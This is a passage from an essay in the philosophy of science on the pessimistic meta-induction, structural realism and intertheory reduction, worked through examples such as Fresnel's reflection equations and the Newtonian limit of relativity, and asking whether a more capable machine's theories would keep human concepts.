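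The philosopher Kyle Stanford objected that realists rely on hindsight. They use present theories to decide both which parts of an old theory were true and which parts made it succeed, so the two lists are bound to agree. Psillos answered that one can identify the parts that made a theory succeed before deciding which were true. Einstein, for example, knew that Newton's theory accounted for 531 arc-seconds per century of the shift in Mercury's orbit, and could credit the law of attraction with that success independently of his own theory. Few cases are so clear, and Dana Tulodziecki has argued that the reply fails for the nineteenth-century theory that bad air causes disease.

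Even where the reply works, accepting it means conceding a good deal about concepts. Psillos defends the predictions of caloric theory by setting aside the claim that heat is a substance, and without that claim little remains of the concept of caloric. Chemists who used caloric successfully were right about something, but their central idea was abandoned. If the same is true of present science, a machine could keep everything that makes human theories work without using some of the concepts people rely on to understand them. Vickers noticed that one can keep removing claims from a theory until only its mathematical structure remains.

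### The base-rate reply

Peter Lewis argued in 2001 that a long list of successful false theories does not show that success is a poor guide to truth. The list could be long simply because most proposed theories are false. Success would be a good test of truth if every true theory succeeded and only 5% of false ones did. The table applies these rates to 1,000 hypothetical theories. In its top row, one in fifty theories is true, the proportion the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses to explain this point.

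| True theories out of 1,000 | Successful and true | Successful but false | Share of successful theories that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 49 | 29% |
| 200 | 200 | 40 | 83% |
| 500 | 500 | 25 | 95% |

Success is an equally good test of truth in every row, and only the base rate, the starting proportion of true theories, differs. If one theory in 121 were true, successful false theories would outnumber successful true ones by Laudan's ratio of six to one. His ratio is therefore compatible with a close connection between success and truth.

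This defends success as a test but does not show that present theories are true. Nobody knows the base rate of true theories among those scientists propose today, which we would need to show that. In *Realist Ennui and the Base Rate Fallacy*, Magnus and Callender consider the charge that the no-miracles argument also lacks this base rate. Even if true theories always succeed and false ones rarely do, a successful theory is probably false when true theories are as rare as in the top row. They use the charge to explain why the debate over the two arguments seems impossible to resolve.

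Base rates matter more when a machine proposes the theories. If it generates a million candidates and nearly all are false, a test that passes 5% of false theories will pass about 50,000 of them. Researchers would need a far stricter test before replacing a human theory with one of these. The problem would be smaller if the machine proposed fewer and better candidates, so a theory's fit to the data means little until researchers know how many others the machine tried.

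### Whether recent science is safer

Laudan's twelve theories all came from before the twentieth century, and he chose them because they had been successful. Moti Mizrahi instead collected 124 theories and drew a random sample of 40. He classed 72% as accepted, 15% as abandoned and 12% as still under debate. The result counts against the view that the history of science is mostly failure, but it does little to show that present theories will last, since scientists may later abandon theories they now accept, as the pessimist expects.

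Ludwig Fahrbach (2011) argued that recent science deserves more weight because there is so much more of it. The numbers of scientists and published papers have doubled every 15 to 20 years for about three centuries, so the abandoned theories on the pessimist's lists date from roughly the first 5% of all scientific work. The best theories of the last 50 to 80 years have gone through the rest of that work, and scientists still accept nearly all of them. Fahrbach challenged his opponents to name even one or two that scientists accepted in that period and later dropped.

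Laudan had described a possible example. Until the 1960s many geologists held that continents do not move sideways, and Laudan considered their theories highly successful. Fahrbach could reply that they were never as successful as the best theories in physics or chemistry, but the more theories he excludes in this way, the fewer theories his optimism covers.

Florian Müller and K. Brad Wray raised more general objections. Müller pointed out that basic results usually come faster than later advances, so twenty times as many papers need not mean twenty times as much progress. Wray noted that someone in 1950 could have used Fahrbach's reasoning to defend the theories of 1890 to 1950, and someone in 1890 could have used it to defend those of the previous sixty years. In Wray's view, both would have been too confident. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that scientists at different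 dates are not equally entitled to confidence. General relativity has far better evidence than Aristotle's crystalline spheres had, and the fact that both had defenders does not make them equally likely to be overturned.

Fahrbach's argument could count against his own conclusion if machines speed up research. With a doubling time of 15 to 20 years, it takes about 65 to 86 years for the work done so far to shrink to 5% of the total. If machines cut the doubling time to two years, it would take less than nine. All scientific work up to now would then be the small early sample, and we could infer as little about the future from the stability of theories since the mid-twentieth century as Fahrbach thinks we can from the history of caloric.

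This reversal removes a reason for confidence in current theories, but it is not a reason to expect them to collapse. There is some reason to expect theories that survived one twentyfold increase in research to survive another. Much also depends on what research the machines do. A million more papers on familiar chemical reactions would barely test the concept of a chemical bond, while a few experiments at energies or scales nobody has reached might test it severely. Fahrbach's measure counts every paper equally, so it cannot distinguish these cases.

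### Alternatives nobody has thought of

Kyle Stanford (2006) argued that the history of science supports a different induction, about scientists rather than theories. Scientists often accept a theory because it beats every rival they can think of. But the theory that later replaced it was frequently one that nobody had yet conceived, even though the evidence of the time supported it just as well. Aristotle's followers, for example, had never conceived of general relativity. Stanford concluded that present scientists probably also fail to conceive of serious alternatives to their theories. This argument is harder to answer by pointing to better evidence, since evidence can only eliminate theories that someone has thought of.

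A machine that searched more of the possible theories would test Stanford's claim that scientists have missed serious alternatives to their own. If it found a theory of chemistry that fitted all the known evidence as well as the present one but posited different things, that would be direct evidence of such alternatives, and nobody would need to infer them from history. If a thorough search turned up only small variations on present chemistry, that would count against Stanford. Greater search power therefore does not strengthen his argument until the results are known.

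A fruitless search would be hard to interpret, however. A program that looks for equations relating temperature, pressure and volume will never propose a theory with a variable that nobody has measured or named. A system that learned from human papers may also miss much of what their authors missed. Stanford's argument would apply to the machine's own preferred theory too, since a still more capable system might think of something better.

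Finding an alternative to a current theory would not settle whether human concepts survive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that if successive theories have much in common, the unconceived theories that replace present ones will not be radically different. A new theory of chemistry, for example, might still contain atoms and electrons and disagree with the current one only about how they interact. Kyle Stanford therefore needs the pessimistic reading of history as well as his own argument from unconceived alternatives.

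### Correcting a theory and dropping a concept

The meta-induction combines two predictions that need separate evidence. The first is that scientists will find present theories at least partly false. William Newton-Smith, a realist, accepted this. He thought history supported the view that any theory will prove false within about 200 years, but he argued that science can still get nearer to the truth. The second prediction is that much of what present theories describe will turn out not to exist, so scientists will drop the concepts for it.

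History supports the first forecast much better than the second. Laudan cites geologists who thought continents could not move sideways and chemists of the 1920s who thought the atomic nucleus had a uniform structure. Both groups were wrong, but their successors kept the concepts of a continent and a nucleus. Laudan used these examples against the claim that successful theories are approximately true, and they damage it. They are poor evidence that better theories discard the concepts of earlier ones, and ether, caloric and phlogiston are better evidence of that.

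The number of concepts scientists have dropped depends partly on one's theory of reference. If a term refers only to things that fit its original description exactly, as Putnam took Feyerabend to hold, Bohr's early term "electron" referred to nothing and scientists drop concepts all the time. On a simple causal theory, scientists almost never drop a concept. "Ether" would refer to whatever is responsible for the behaviour of light, so Fresnel would have been talking about the electromagnetic field. Putnam's principle of benefit of the doubt falls between these extremes, but it requires judging which corrections to the original description are reasonable. We would have to make the same judgement to decide whether a machine's theory was about our electrons.

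A concept can keep its referent and still change so much that people have to relearn it. On Putnam's account, quantum mechanics describes the same electrons as Bohr's early theory. A physicist who knew only the early theory would still have had to learn that an electron's position and momentum cannot both be precise, which makes no sense for a small ball in orbit. Similarly, if a machine corrects the human theory of electrons, the correction may still be hard for people to follow.

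Statistics about theories in general are also a poor guide to any particular concept. At the end of the nineteenth century, physicists who distrusted hypotheses about unobservable things pointed out how many such hypotheses scientists had abandoned, and some expected atoms to be abandoned too. Within about a decade, Einstein's and Jean Perrin's work on Brownian motion had convinced most of the leading sceptics. Perrin's experiments gave precise values for the weight and size of atoms, and these values agreed with one another. Agreement like this is better evidence that a machine would keep a concept than the average lifetime of theories is.

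### The limits of a human sample

Scientists can build highly successful theories around concepts that later scientists discard. One good historical case is enough to show this, but the historical record doesn't support a firm estimate of how often it happens. Any percentage depends on how one counts theories, decides which were successful, and judges when a concept has been discarded, and philosophers have no agreed way to do any of these.

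The historical record may also overstate how much of the continuity between theories is due to nature. If Putnam and Boyd are right that scientists look for successors that preserve the old laws, some of the continuity comes from the way people search. Boyd would answer that the strategy would not keep working unless the old laws were nearly true. Testing this would require comparably able theorists who ignored the old laws, and history offers few clean examples. Laudan denied that scientists generally follow the strategy, and found signs of it only rarely, mostly in mechanics. He knew of nobody who had criticised the wave theory of light for failing to preserve the mechanisms of the particle theory. If he is right, continuity outside mechanics is better evidence about nature, but he also found little of it there. A machine that worked from observations alone, without human theories to preserve,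 could help show how much of the continuity comes from nature and how much from the way people search.

The historical record is also a limited guide because historians mostly compare a theory with its immediate successor, whereas a much more capable learner might arrive at a theory several replacements beyond ours. Suppose each major change keeps 90% of a science's central concepts. After seven changes, fewer than half of the original concepts would remain, even though each change had looked like a refinement. Real losses are unlikely to be so even. Concepts such as the atom have already survived several changes of theory, and if such concepts are more likely to survive later changes, the share that remains will fall more slowly.

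## Structural realism and what survives a change of theory

Some realists keep only the mathematics of an abandoned theory. In 1989 the philosopher John Worrall argued that people should believe in the relations that successful theories describe and suspend belief about what the related things are. He presented this position, structural realism, as the best of both worlds. If a theory's structure is roughly right, its successful predictions are no miracle. The abandonment of the ether is also no objection, since a structural realist never believed in it. Henri Poincaré had held a similar view at the start of the twentieth century. He thought it mattered little that physicists now said "electric current" where they had once said "motion", provided the relations stayed the same.

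### One equation from two accounts of light

Worrall's main case was the reflection of light. In the 1820s Fresnel treated light as a sideways vibration of the ether, which he took to be an elastic solid. When a beam reaches a sheet of glass, some of it bounces back. Let $i$ be the angle between the incoming beam and a line perpendicular to the surface, and $r$ the angle between that line and the beam inside the glass. The angles obey $\sin i = n \sin r$, where $n$ is the refractive index, about 1.5 for ordinary glass. Fresnel's equations give the reflected amplitude $R$ (the size of the vibration) as a fraction of the incoming amplitude $I$. Leaving out signs, they are

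$$\frac{R_\parallel}{I_\parallel} = \frac{\tan(i-r)}{\tan(i+r)}, \qquad \frac{R_\perp}{I_\perp} = \frac{\sin(i-r)}{\sin(i+r)}.$$

The subscript $\parallel$ marks vibrations in the plane that contains both beams, and $\perp$ marks vibrations at right angles to that plane.

When a beam strikes the glass head-on, both angles shrink to zero. The sine and tangent of a small angle nearly equal the angle itself, so $i$ is close to $nr$ and both fractions become

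$$\frac{nr-r}{nr+r} = \frac{n-1}{n+1} = \frac{0.5}{2.5} = 0.2.$$

The energy of light is proportional to the square of its amplitude, so the surface reflects $0.2^2 = 0.04$, or 4 per cent, of the light.

Maxwell's theory gives the same number, although light in his theory is a wave in electric and magnetic fields. Let $a$, $b$ and $c$ be the amplitudes of the incoming, reflected and transmitted waves when light hits the surface head-on. Each theory gives two conditions at the surface.

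| | Fresnel's elastic ether | Maxwell's fields |
|---|---|---|
| What $a$, $b$ and $c$ measure | How far the ether moves sideways | The strength of the electric field |
| Why $a + b = c$ | The ether on both sides of the surface moves together | The electric field along the surface is the same on both sides |
| Why $a - b = nc$ | No energy is lost, and the ether is $n^2$ times as dense in glass | The magnetic field along the surface is the same on both sides, and in glass it is $n$ times as strong for a given electric field |

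Fresnel's second condition comes from conservation of energy. A wave in the denser ether travels $n$ times more slowly and carries energy at a rate proportional to $nc^2$, so $a^2 - b^2 = nc^2$. Dividing this by $a + b = c$ gives $a - b = nc$. Both theories therefore give $b/a = (1-n)/(1+n) = -0.2$, where the minus sign means that reflection turns the wave upside down.

Maxwell still believed in an ether, and Hendrik Lorentz derived the reflection laws from Maxwell's theory in 1875. Physicists later gave up the ether but kept the equations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Realism* (2007) quotes Worrall, who called this a continuity "of form or structure, not of content".

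The derivation suggests that more than form survived. Both theories make the same claims about what light does, including that it vibrates sideways and that its reflection conserves energy. Psillos objected on such grounds that Worrall had separated a thing's structure too sharply from its nature, which Psillos argued includes how the thing behaves and what laws it obeys. On his reading, Fresnel was right about some of light's properties and wrong about others, which is close to ordinary realism.

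### Whether the case is typical

Worrall admitted that Fresnel's equations were unusual in surviving intact. More often, old equations hold only approximately, in a limited range of conditions. But Fresnel's equations are not the only example of continuity. Rudolf Clausius kept the second law of thermodynamics, which Sadi Carnot had reached while treating heat as a fluid. Fresnel's equations have also survived another change in what physicists think light is. They give a value of 0.2 for light hitting glass head-on, and in quantum electrodynamics the square of that number is the probability that a particle of light comes back from the glass.

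Phlogiston chemists and Lavoisier disagreed about what happens when something burns. But both classed burning, breathing and heating a metal until it turns to powder as one kind of process, and both treated smelting ore as the reverse. So Kuhn could be right that nobody can translate "phlogiston" into modern chemistry, even though the relations among these processes survived the change of theory.

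Philosophers chose these examples because they fit, and nobody has counted how often structure survives. Laudan's list of abandoned theories has the same weakness. Gerhard Schurz (2009) offered a more general argument, a theorem showing that successive theories which share empirical content also share theoretical content. The theorem does not guarantee that the shared content will be as informative as Fresnel's equations. Some sciences also have few equations to keep. When germ theory replaced the theory that bad air causes disease, it kept some links between dirt and disease, but its main discovery was the bacteria, and a structural realist has little to say about them.

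Psillos also raised the possibility that scientists keep old mathematics because it is convenient. Unless the kept structure shows that both theories describe the same reality, its survival may be, in his words, merely "a pragmatic feature of scientific practice" (quoted in Stemeroff 2022). For example, a physicist who already knows how to solve wave equations has a reason to use them in the next theory.

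### Epistemic and ontic versions

James Ladyman pointed out in 1998 that structural realism could be a claim about knowledge or a claim about the world. According to epistemic structural realism, we can know only structure, so something may lie behind the equations for light, but we cannot learn what it is through science. Ladyman and Steven French defend ontic structural realism, the view that structure is all there is, or is at least more basic than objects.

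Part of their case comes from quantum mechanics. Two electrons can be in a joint state in which their spins are certain to be opposite, although neither has a definite spin of its own. They can also share the same spatial state, so that no property of either one distinguishes it from the other. If every fact about the pair is a relation, it is hard to say what makes them two objects. Critics reply that a relation needs things to relate. Michael Esfeld takes a middle position, on which objects exist but have no properties beyond their relations to one another.

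Epistemic and ontic structural realists would disagree about how to describe a machine whose theory has different objects from ours but the same relations. On the epistemic view, the machine and its human readers are equally ignorant of what lies behind the equations. On the ontic view, nothing lies behind them, and the two theories may differ only in vocabulary.

### Newman's objection

In 1927, Bertrand Russell defended an extreme form of the epistemic view, claiming that science reveals only the logical structure of the unobserved world. The mathematician M. H. A. Newman (1928) replied in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"* that such knowledge would amount to almost nothing.

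Suppose a theory's only content is that some relation puts three hidden things in a line. In standard logic, a relation is a set of ordered pairs. Three things form nine ordered pairs, so there are $2^9 = 512$ relations among them, and six of these put the things in a line. Any three things therefore have such a relation among them, and the theory implies only that there are three things. The same reasoning works for more complicated structures, as long as there are enough objects.

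Modern versions of the argument use a device from the philosopher Frank Ramsey. To form a theory's Ramsey sentence, one replaces each theoretical term with "something". "Ether fills the glass and makes the detector flash" becomes "Something fills the glass and makes the detector flash". If $O$ stands for the observational terms and $T$ for the theoretical ones, a theory $\Pi(O, T)$ becomes

$$\exists t\; \Pi(O, t).$$

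William Demopoulos and Michael Friedman showed in 1985 that if a theory is consistent and its observable consequences are all true, its Ramsey sentence is also true, provided the world contains the right number of things. Russell's realism then amounts to the view that theories only need to fit the observations. *The Newman Objection to Ramsey Sentence Structuralism* (2013) warns against the common exaggeration that the Ramsey sentence states only how many things there are. The sentence keeps the theory's observational terms, so it also states everything the theory implies about observations.

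Worrall and Elie Zahar accepted much of this and argued that the remaining content was enough for a form of realism. Votsis, in *Is Structure Not Enough?*, argues that the triviality charge does not show that structural claims are uninformative. These replies defend the position by weakening it. Another reply keeps terms such as "extended", which apply to both visible and invisible things, instead of replacing them with "something". Demopoulos answered that the resulting sentence still has no content beyond the observations and a claim about how many things exist.

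A better reply is to restrict which relations count. Joseph Melia and Juha Saatsi added phrases such as "it is physically necessary that" to the language of the theory, a move Yudell examines in *Melia and Saatsi on structural realism*. Fresnel's equations let us work out how much light glass would reflect if it were denser, whereas an arbitrary set of pairs of teacups supports no claim about what would happen if someone moved one. Ladyman and Don Ross likewise deny that relations are sets of pairs. *Relational Observables, Quiddities, and Structural Realism* (2025) argues that when observable things are what they are because of their place in such a structure, we cannot separate them from the unobservable ones, as writing a Ramsey sentence requires.

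This answer makes structural realists less modest, because they must now claim to know which relations are physically necessary. It also does not settle whether structural realism explains theory change. Ladyman notes that a Ramsey sentence refers to the same entities as the original theory, only less directly, so the Ramsey sentence of an ether theory still implies that something plays the ether's part. Ainsworth (2008), in *Structural realism A critical appraisal*, doubts that the weaker epistemic version can accommodate the pessimistic meta-induction. Mark Newman (2005), in *Ramsey Sentence Realism as an Answer to the Pessimistic Meta-Induction*, finds five serious problems in Worrall's account but thinks a rival version by Pierre Cruse and David Papineau solves them.

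### What a machine should share with people

A structural realist expects a more capable machine to keep our equations, at least where experiments have confirmed them. Unlike a convergent realist, they have no firm expectation that its theories will still include electrons. The machine might describe reflection using something people have no word for, instead of fields, particles of light or an ether, but its theory should still contain a quantity that is multiplied by −0.2 when light bounces off glass.

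Worrall claimed that more than the observed results carries over when one theory replaces another. Predicting that glass reflects 4 per cent of the light would be a poor test of this, since any accurate theory must do that. A soap film offers a better test. A film much thinner than a wavelength of light looks black, because the reflections from its front and back have opposite signs and almost cancel. Measurements of brightness from a single surface never show the sign. If a machine learned only from such measurements and its theory then predicted the black film, the theory would probably contain something that works like Fresnel's amplitude. It would count against structural realism if the theory predicted everything as well as our optics does but contained nothing that worked like an amplitude. If the theory had something like an amplitude and also kept our fields and particles, ordinary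 realism would have predicted more of what survived than structural realism did.

Newman's objection also applies to this test. If researchers pair 1,000 internal states of a network with 1,000 arrangements of the planets, any relation among the arrangements will match some set of pairs of states, so they are guaranteed to find "the same structure" whichever pairing they choose. To avoid this trivial result, they could fix a simple pairing using some of the cases and check whether it holds for the rest. They could also change an internal state and see whether the output changes as the matching equation predicts. This second check relies on the idea of physical necessity, since it asks what would happen if something were different.

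Comparing networks is a looser test of structural realism. Culcu (2025), in *Bridging Philosophy and Machine Learning*, says networks of different designs should converge if they discover real patterns, but ordinary realists expect this too. Findings that networks agree more about which inputs are neighbours than about the distances between them give structural realism some support. However, being neighbours is a relation among examples, and Worrall was concerned with laws.

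A machine may also miss lasting relations because of its training. *Against All Likelihood* (Lopez-Paz, 2026), which draws on the Fresnel case, gives an example in which a quantity $X_1$ causes $Y$, which in turn causes $X_2$. The amount of random variation, $e$, differs between settings. The best prediction of $Y$ from $X_1$ is always $X_1$ itself, but the best prediction from $X_2$ is $X_2$ multiplied by $e^2/(e^2 + \tfrac{1}{2})$, which is 0.33 when $e$ is 0.5 and 0.95 when $e$ is 3. A learner trained in one setting predicts best there by using both quantities, but its formula then fails in other settings. Lopez-Paz wants to train machines on relations that hold across settings, though he concedes that the evidence for an earlier method of this kind was limited. A machine trained in one setting might therefore lack our equations without refuting structural realism.

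### Whether grasping the relations is enough

Lopez-Paz retells a thought experiment by the philosopher Moritz Schlick which suggests that people would miss little if they could follow the equations in a machine's theory but not its account of what exists. In it, surgeons swap the nerves from a patient's eyes and ears, so that the patient hears light and sees sound. Schlick thought that a sufficiently intelligent patient would still discover exactly the same laws of nature, in which case what an experience is like would make no difference to the science.

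But Schlick's patient can still tell which experience comes from a lamp. Someone who could only rearrange the symbols in Fresnel's equations, without knowing that $i$ is an angle or how to measure it, would know nothing about light. Knowing the relations counts as understanding only when a person can connect some of them to the world, as Kuhn's physics students did with springs and falling bodies.

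Versions of structural realism differ on whether a person who has the relations and can apply them has the whole concept. On the ontic view, they do. On the epistemic view, there is more to know, but the machine does not represent it either. An ordinary realist would say that a student who can calculate that a glass surface reflects about 4 per cent of the light striking it head-on, but has never heard of fields, lacks part of the explanation and could learn it.

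A practical standard for understanding is whether a person can use the relations in a case nobody has shown them, such as the soap film. By that standard, many physicists understand quantum mechanics although they disagree about what it describes. People may likewise be able to learn a machine's concept without knowing what it refers to. But structural realism doesn't imply that the relations will be short enough to learn, as Fresnel's equations are, and a machine's equations might need a million terms.

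## Whether a machine's theory would contain human physics as a limiting case

Physics is the best place to test the realist claim that an old theory becomes a limiting case of its successor, because physicists can write both theories as equations and try to derive the old one from the new. Many require this derivation to succeed, and call the requirement the correspondence principle. Michael Berry (2001), in *Chaos and the semiclassical limit of quantum mechanics*, writes that the classical world should emerge from quantum mechanics wherever Planck's constant, which sets the size of quantum effects, is negligible. Likewise, relativity should give Newton's results for slow bodies in weak gravity.

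### Two uses of the word "reduction"

In 1973 the philosopher Thomas Nickles pointed out that philosophers and physicists use "reduction" in different senses. Philosophers who follow Ernest Nagel say that thermodynamics reduces to the mechanics of molecules if its laws can be deduced from that mechanics together with bridge laws, which connect terms such as "temperature" to properties of molecules. Physicists use the word in the opposite direction, saying that relativity reduces to Newton's mechanics when a limit or a similar operation turns its equations into Newton's. Nickles thought that Nagel's kind of reduction explains one theory by another, while the physicists' kind mainly justifies an old theory by showing why it succeeded.

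Strict deduction of an old theory from a new one fails even in easy cases. Galileo's law says that a body near the ground falls with constant acceleration, but Newton's theory implies that the acceleration varies with height, by about 0.003 per cent over 100 metres. The two are inconsistent, so Galileo's law cannot follow from Newton's theory. According to Palacios's *Intertheory Relations in Physics*, Kenneth Schaffner proposed in 1967 that the new theory should instead yield a corrected version of the old one, close to the original and able to show why the original worked. Taking a limit can show how close the corrected version is to the original.

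### Newton's energy from Einstein's

In special relativity, a body of mass $m$ moving at speed $v$ has energy $\gamma mc^2$, where $c$ is the speed of light and $\gamma = 1/\sqrt{1-v^2/c^2}$. A body at rest has energy $mc^2$, so its energy of motion is $K = (\gamma - 1)mc^2$. Mathematicians can write $\gamma$ as an endless sum,

$$\gamma = 1 + \frac{1}{2}\frac{v^2}{c^2} + \frac{3}{8}\frac{v^4}{c^4} + \frac{5}{16}\frac{v^6}{c^6} + \cdots,$$

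which gives

$$K = \frac{1}{2}mv^2 + \frac{3}{8}\frac{mv^4}{c^2} + \frac{5}{16}\frac{mv^6}{c^4} + \cdots.$$

The leading term is Newton's formula, and the others shrink faster than it does as the body slows down.

| Speed | Newton's energy, as a fraction of $mc^2$ | Einstein's energy, as a fraction of $mc^2$ | Newton's figure is too low by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.8 km per second (a low satellite) | $3.4 \times 10^{-10}$ | $3.4 \times 10^{-10}$ | One part in two billion |
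| One tenth of light speed | 0.005 | 0.005038 | 0.75% |
| Half of light speed | 0.125 | 0.1547 | 19% |
| Nine tenths of light speed | 0.405 | 1.294 | 69% |

Textbooks sometimes describe this limit as letting $c$ go to infinity, although the speed of light is fixed. The description is harmless here because the two formulas differ only through the ratio $v/c$, which is small for a slow body. Nickles required the operations in a reduction to make physical sense, and letting $v/c$ become small meets that requirement.

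### Newton's gravity from Einstein's

General relativity describes gravity with a metric, a set of numbers at each point that gives the times and distances between neighbouring events. *The Newtonian limit in general relativity* begins the derivation by splitting the metric into two parts,

$$g_{\mu\nu} = \eta_{\mu\nu} + h_{\mu\nu},$$

where $\eta_{\mu\nu}$ is the metric without gravity and $h_{\mu\nu}$ is a small correction that stays constant in time. At the earth's surface, the correction to the time part, $h_{00}$, is about 1.4 parts in a billion.

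A falling body follows a geodesic, the straightest path available in curved spacetime. If it moves much more slowly than light, only the time part of the correction affects it noticeably, and its acceleration is

$$\mathbf{a} = \frac{c^2}{2}\nabla h_{00}.$$

Newton's acceleration is $\mathbf{a} = -\nabla\Phi$, where $\Phi$ is the gravitational potential. The two agree if $h_{00} = -2\Phi/c^2$. Einstein's field equations say how matter curves spacetime, and for slow matter of density $\rho$ their time part becomes

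$$-\frac{1}{2}\nabla^2 h_{00} = \frac{4\pi G\rho}{c^2}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \nabla^2\Phi = 4\pi G\rho.$$

This is Poisson's equation, the modern form of Newton's law. Outside a round body of mass $M$ its solution is $\Phi = -GM/r$, which makes things fall with acceleration $GM/r^2$.

The derivation recovers Newton's predictions for slow bodies but not his picture of space. In general relativity, space is slightly curved even in weak fields, which astonished Einstein when he discovered it in 1915. This curvature barely affects the motion of planets, but it does affect light, so a Newtonian calculation gives only half of the sun's bending of passing starlight.

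Deriving Newtonian gravity from a new theory does not settle which quantity in that theory is Newton's potential. *Scalar torsion and a new symmetry of general relativity* (2012) rewrites general relativity with an extra field that can absorb part of the metric, and the potential then corresponds to a combination of $h_{00}$ and the extra field. A machine's theory might likewise express one of our quantities as a combination of several of its own, with no single counterpart.

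### Whether the derived mass is Newton's mass

Kuhn argued in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* that the derivation of Newton's mechanics from Einstein's does not produce Newton's theory. The $m$ in the derivation's last line still stands for Einstein's mass, which can be converted into energy, whereas Newton's mass is conserved. At low speeds, measurements of the two agree, but Kuhn thought they remained different concepts. To get Newton's laws, one has to reinterpret the symbols, and only someone who already knows both theories can do that.

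Relativity also has two quantities that could correspond to Newton's mass. Rest mass is the same for every observer, while relativistic mass, $\gamma m$, grows with speed. The philosopher Hartry Field argued in 1973 that nothing in Newton's usage determined which of them he meant, so his word partly referred to both. Physicists now mostly use rest mass, but the rest mass of a whole need not equal the total rest mass of its parts, an equality Newton took for granted. A helium nucleus, for example, has about 0.8 per cent less mass than its protons and neutrons have separately.

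A realist can answer that the limit restores Newton's laws about mass as well as his formula for energy. When carbon burns, the products are lighter than the ingredients by the energy released divided by $c^2$, or about one part in ten billion. No chemist of Newton's or Lavoisier's time could have detected this difference. Relativity therefore explains why treating mass as conserved and additive worked so well.

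Kuhn is right that the symbols in the derivation of Newton's laws from relativity keep their relativistic meanings, and that a physicist who knew only Newtonian mechanics would have to relearn "mass". But on his own account, a concept's meaning depends largely on its role in laws, and the derivation approximately recovers the role of Newtonian mass. The oxygen theory recovered far less of the role of phlogiston. Still, the derivation alone is not enough to establish whether relativity refined the concept of mass or replaced it.

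### Rebuilding Newton's theory to fit the limit

Kuhn also wrote that scientists must transform an old theory before they can present it as a special case of the new one. Gravity illustrates this well. The derivation above recovers equations for a weak field in convenient coordinates, but a limit of the whole theory has to say what happens to spacetime. In general relativity a single metric measures both time and distance. *The 1+3-Newton-Cartan system and Newton-Cartan cosmology* (2020) sets $\lambda = 1/c^2$ and expands the metric and its inverse for small $\lambda$:

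$$g^{\alpha\beta} = h^{\alpha\beta} + \cdots, \qquad g_{\alpha\beta} = -\frac{1}{\lambda}\tau_\alpha\tau_\beta + \cdots.$$

As $\lambda$ goes to zero, the single metric splits into $h^{\alpha\beta}$, which measures distances in space, and $\tau_\alpha$, which measures time. (This $h$ is not the small correction used earlier.) Neither can replace the other, and no single metric combines them.

Newton's original theory does not include this machinery, since it treats gravity as a force acting across a fixed space. The result belongs to Newton-Cartan theory, which the mathematician Élie Cartan introduced in the 1920s. It makes the same predictions as Newton's but treats gravity as curvature, as Einstein did. Converting it back into a theory of forces requires choosing which motions count as unaccelerated, and the theory allows more than one choice.

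According to Dautcourt's *Post-Newtonian extension of the Newton-Cartan theory*, the limit is not quite Newton-Cartan theory, because it also contains a Coriolis field, like the sideways force on a rotating platform, and a scalar field relating Newton's time to the time that clocks show. Under suitable conditions on the universe as a whole, both fields become constant and the limit is Newton's own theory. In 1981 Jürgen Ehlers built a framework that contains both Einstein's and Newton's theories, so that one can ask whether a family of solutions to Einstein's theory converges to a solution of Newton's. The *Editorial Note* (2019) to his paper surveys the work that followed.

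Convergence also depends on which quantities one compares. Two models of the solar system might give nearly the same planetary positions but differ more on the readings of two clocks carried along different routes. Fletcher (2019), in *On the Reduction of General Relativity to Newtonian Gravitation*, shows that defining the reduction requires choosing which observable quantities the limit must approximate well. Anyone asking whether a machine's theory contains human physics as a limiting case must make the same choice.

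### Limits that do not arrive smoothly

The expansion of kinetic energy is a regular limit, which means that the new theory's answers approach the old one's smoothly. In a singular limit the answers at the end are different in kind from those on the way. An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intertheory Relations in Physics*, by the philosopher Robert Batterman, illustrates this with the equation

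$$\varepsilon x^2 + x - 9 = 0.$$

The equation $\varepsilon x^2 + x - 9 = 0$ has two solutions whenever $\varepsilon$ is greater than zero. When $\varepsilon$ is 0.01 they are about 8.31 and −108, and when $\varepsilon$ is 0.0001 they are about 8.99 and −10,009. As $\varepsilon$ shrinks to zero, one solution approaches 9 and the other goes to minus infinity, so at $\varepsilon = 0$ only $x = 9$ is left. The existence of the second solution cannot be inferred from $x - 9 = 0$ alone.

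Light gives a physical example. In ray optics, two torches shining on one spot make it twice as bright as one. In wave optics, the brightness is $2 + 2\cos 2\phi$, where $\phi$ depends on how the waves line up, so it varies between 0 and 4 times that of a single torch. This should produce light and dark stripes on the lit surface. *Singular Limits* (Berry, 2002) gives their spacing as $\lambda/2\theta$, where $\lambda$ is the wavelength and $\theta$ the angle between the beams. For green light and an angle of 0.1 radians, that is about 2.5 thousandths of a millimetre. As the wavelength shrinks, the stripes get closer together but do not fade, so the brightness at a given point does not converge to 2. The value of 2 returns only after averaging over the stripes, which is justified because eyes cannot resolve them and the two torches are not coordinated.

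Berry concludes that the older theory reduces to the newer one, though recovering it takes an extra idea about averaging. Batterman goes further and concludes that reduction fails where the limit is singular. He points to caustics, the lines or surfaces where light rays focus, as in a rainbow. Ray optics gives a caustic infinite brightness, which is impossible. Wave optics gives it a finite brightness, but Batterman argues that explaining the pattern requires the rays as well as the waves.

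Gordon Belot replied that a mathematician who had only the wave equation could define the rays from it. Batterman answered that she would not know which conditions to impose on the equation without the older theory to suggest them. Both replies appear in *Is the classical limit "singular"?* (Steeger and Feintzeig 2021). A machine that had learned wave optics without being trained on ray optics could help settle the matter. If it introduced something like rays to explain rainbows, Belot's position would look better. But a machine with enough computing power might calculate every rainbow from the waves and never need rays, and people using its theory would then lack a concept they find indispensable.

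### The classical limit of quantum mechanics

One difficulty in quantum mechanics is that Planck's constant has a fixed value. Physicists usually say that letting $\hbar$ (the constant divided by $2\pi$) go to zero means considering systems whose typical action, a quantity with the same units, is very large compared with $\hbar$. This is not enough to recover classical motion because, as *The Geometry of Reduction* (2018) points out, a quantum state can remain spread out in position and momentum however small $\hbar$ becomes. One also has to choose states that are narrow in both.

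Time also complicates the limit, because an isolated quantum system cannot be chaotic in the way a classical one can. Berry cites a calculation that quantum effects would suppress the chaotic tumbling of Saturn's moon Hyperion within a few decades if the moon were isolated. A single photon from the sun prevents this suppression in about $10^{-50}$ seconds. It does so through decoherence, in which contact with the surroundings destroys the phase relations between parts of a quantum state. Decoherence explains why large objects do not show interference, but not why a measurement has one outcome rather than another.

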